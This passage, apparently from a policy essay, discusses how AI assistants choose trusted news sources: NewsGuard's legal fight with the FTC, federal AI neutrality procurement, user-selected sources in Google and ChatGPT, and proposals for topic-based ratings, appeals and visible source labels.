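The courts haven't settled the dispute. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction in April because it had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) covers the 6 October appeal hearing, where the judges asked what harm the firm had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. Media Matters had more success with a similar claim. In August 2025, a judge blocked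 the FTC's demand to that group, finding that it was probably retaliatory, according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (Chen and Moore, 2025). The FTC appealed. The Global Disinformation Index has also sued the FTC.

The FTC's argument is strongest on collusion. If competing agencies agreed to use one blacklist, advertisers lost a choice, even if every rating on the list was fair. The argument is weaker for the Omnicom order, which limits how one company may choose sources when it acts alone. Individual advertisers remain free to choose, as the FTC emphasised when it proposed the order, but an agency can't offer them a rated list as its default.

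None of these orders applies to AI assistants, but they could still matter. *FTC Focus*, a column by the law firm Proskauer, draws lessons from the April settlement for any industry that coordinates on politically sensitive subjects through trade associations. AI companies that jointly adopted one firm's list of unreliable sites might face the same accusation. The orders also put pressure on the firms that produce the ratings. NewsGuard told the FTC that answering the agency's demand had cost the company more than 28% of its revenue from advertising services.

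The government has acted more directly on AI neutrality through its own purchases. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order doesn't govern assistants sold to the public, although a company might well prefer to train one model for both markets.

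### Should a public body decide?

A public body could hold hearings, give reasons and answer to voters, which no AI company has to do. But it would also be judging sources that report on the government. A ministry that could lower a newspaper's rating would be tempted to do so after a critical story, and a new government could quickly reverse the list after an election. People who think NewsGuard or the FTC is biased have reason to worry about giving this power to a future government they oppose.

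Public bodies have a better case for requiring disclosure than for deciding which sources assistants should trust. For example, a rule that assistants must reveal their lists of blocked sites would let critics find a biased list without requiring an official to write the correct one.

### Crowds and users

Crowds are harder for any one interest to control, although X's Community Notes are rare and slow to appear. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, from May 2026, describes another crowd-based approach, a "Highly Cited" badge for articles that many other stories cite. The badge could help readers find the original report among a dozen rewritten ones. However, citation counts measure influence, so a false report could also earn the badge if it is widely repeated. Connected websites could also try to earn it by citing one another.

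Letting users choose their sources avoids the need for a common standard. The same Google announcement extends Preferred Sources, a feature for picking favourite websites, to Google's AI answers, which now label links to those sites. Google doesn't say there that the choice affects which pages the answer is based on. The feature has a stronger effect in Top Stories, the news box in ordinary search results, where chosen outlets appear more often, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026).

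OpenAI gives users firmer control in deep research, a ChatGPT mode that spends longer on a question and writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can list websites and restrict the research to them. Another setting gives the listed sites more weight but still lets ChatGPT search the rest of the web. This setting leaves room for the model's judgement, so users can't be sure how much it affects the research.

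Thomson and Hourigan (2026), in *Are Google's 'preferred sources' a good thing for online news?*, contrast this kind of control with passively receiving whatever a search engine ranks as relevant. The control is valuable, especially to someone who knows that a small local paper covers the trams better than the national press. But any website that publishes fresh content is eligible for Preferred Sources, and Google encourages site owners to ask readers to add them, so the owner of the *Kalamazoo Beacon* could ask too.

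Many users would also struggle to choose well. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true. Users who don't find this easy need a good default more than a settings page, and whoever sets the default will decide which sources the assistant trusts for most people.

### When the outsider is right

All of these candidates have to decide how much to favour institutions. Established newspapers, journals and agencies employ people to check facts, face consequences when they get things wrong and usually publish corrections. But a government can capture an agency, an industry can fund the experts who study it, and members of a profession can share a mistaken belief for decades. Outsiders are then more likely than insiders to notice the error, and an assistant instructed to discount outsiders will miss it.

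A small calculation shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose an institution is correct 95% of the time and an outsider 60%, their errors are independent, and a question has two equally likely answers. When they disagree, the probability that the outsider is right is

(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

An assistant that has no other evidence should side with the institution. But the outsider would be right in about 73 of 1,000 such disagreements, and an assistant that never mentioned outsiders would omit the correct claim in each of those cases. If the institution's conduct is in question and its reliability falls to 70%, the outsider's chance of being right rises to 39%, even though the outsider is no more reliable than before.

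This is a good argument for rating sources by topic. The transport authority could keep a high rating for its timetables and get a lower one for its explanations of its own delays, and *China Daily* could score differently on Chinese politics and on sport. But rating 36,000 sources on ten topics would take 360,000 ratings, each based on fewer articles. Topic ratings would also help least with domestic politics, where the accusations of bias are most serious.

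When a rating firm publishes its criteria, an outlet's supporters can check whether the firm treated the outlet the same way as its rivals. People still argue about NewsGuard despite its published criteria, partly because critics can object to a firm's rules even if they accept that it follows them. Imitators can also use published criteria to learn what to copy. This matters most for criteria that a new site can meet within hours, such as having a page that names an editor.

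An appeal can correct an individual mistake if someone other than the original rater hears it. Large outlets would use appeals more than small ones, because they have lawyers and know their scores. An engineer who posts an inspection report on a blog may never learn that an assistant didn't use it. Reviewing a random sample of low ratings, whether or not anyone complains, would catch some of these cases.

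Visible labels best answer the objection about marginal voices, because they keep the source visible and let readers disagree with the rating. The most useful labels state facts a reader can check, such as "a campaign group owns this site", rather than only a score. Chatbots rarely offered such facts in NewsGuard's election audit. But a label can't change an answer that already relies on the source, and it can't help with a source that the assistant read but didn't cite.

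It seems best to divide the decision. Competing rating firms could supply facts about owners and past errors, and the operator could choose a default suited to its subject. Users could see what that default excludes and change it, and the AI company could publish its own source instructions. This would not protect a user who adds a fake local newspaper to their preferred sites, so the assistant should still show a label naming the newspaper's owner.
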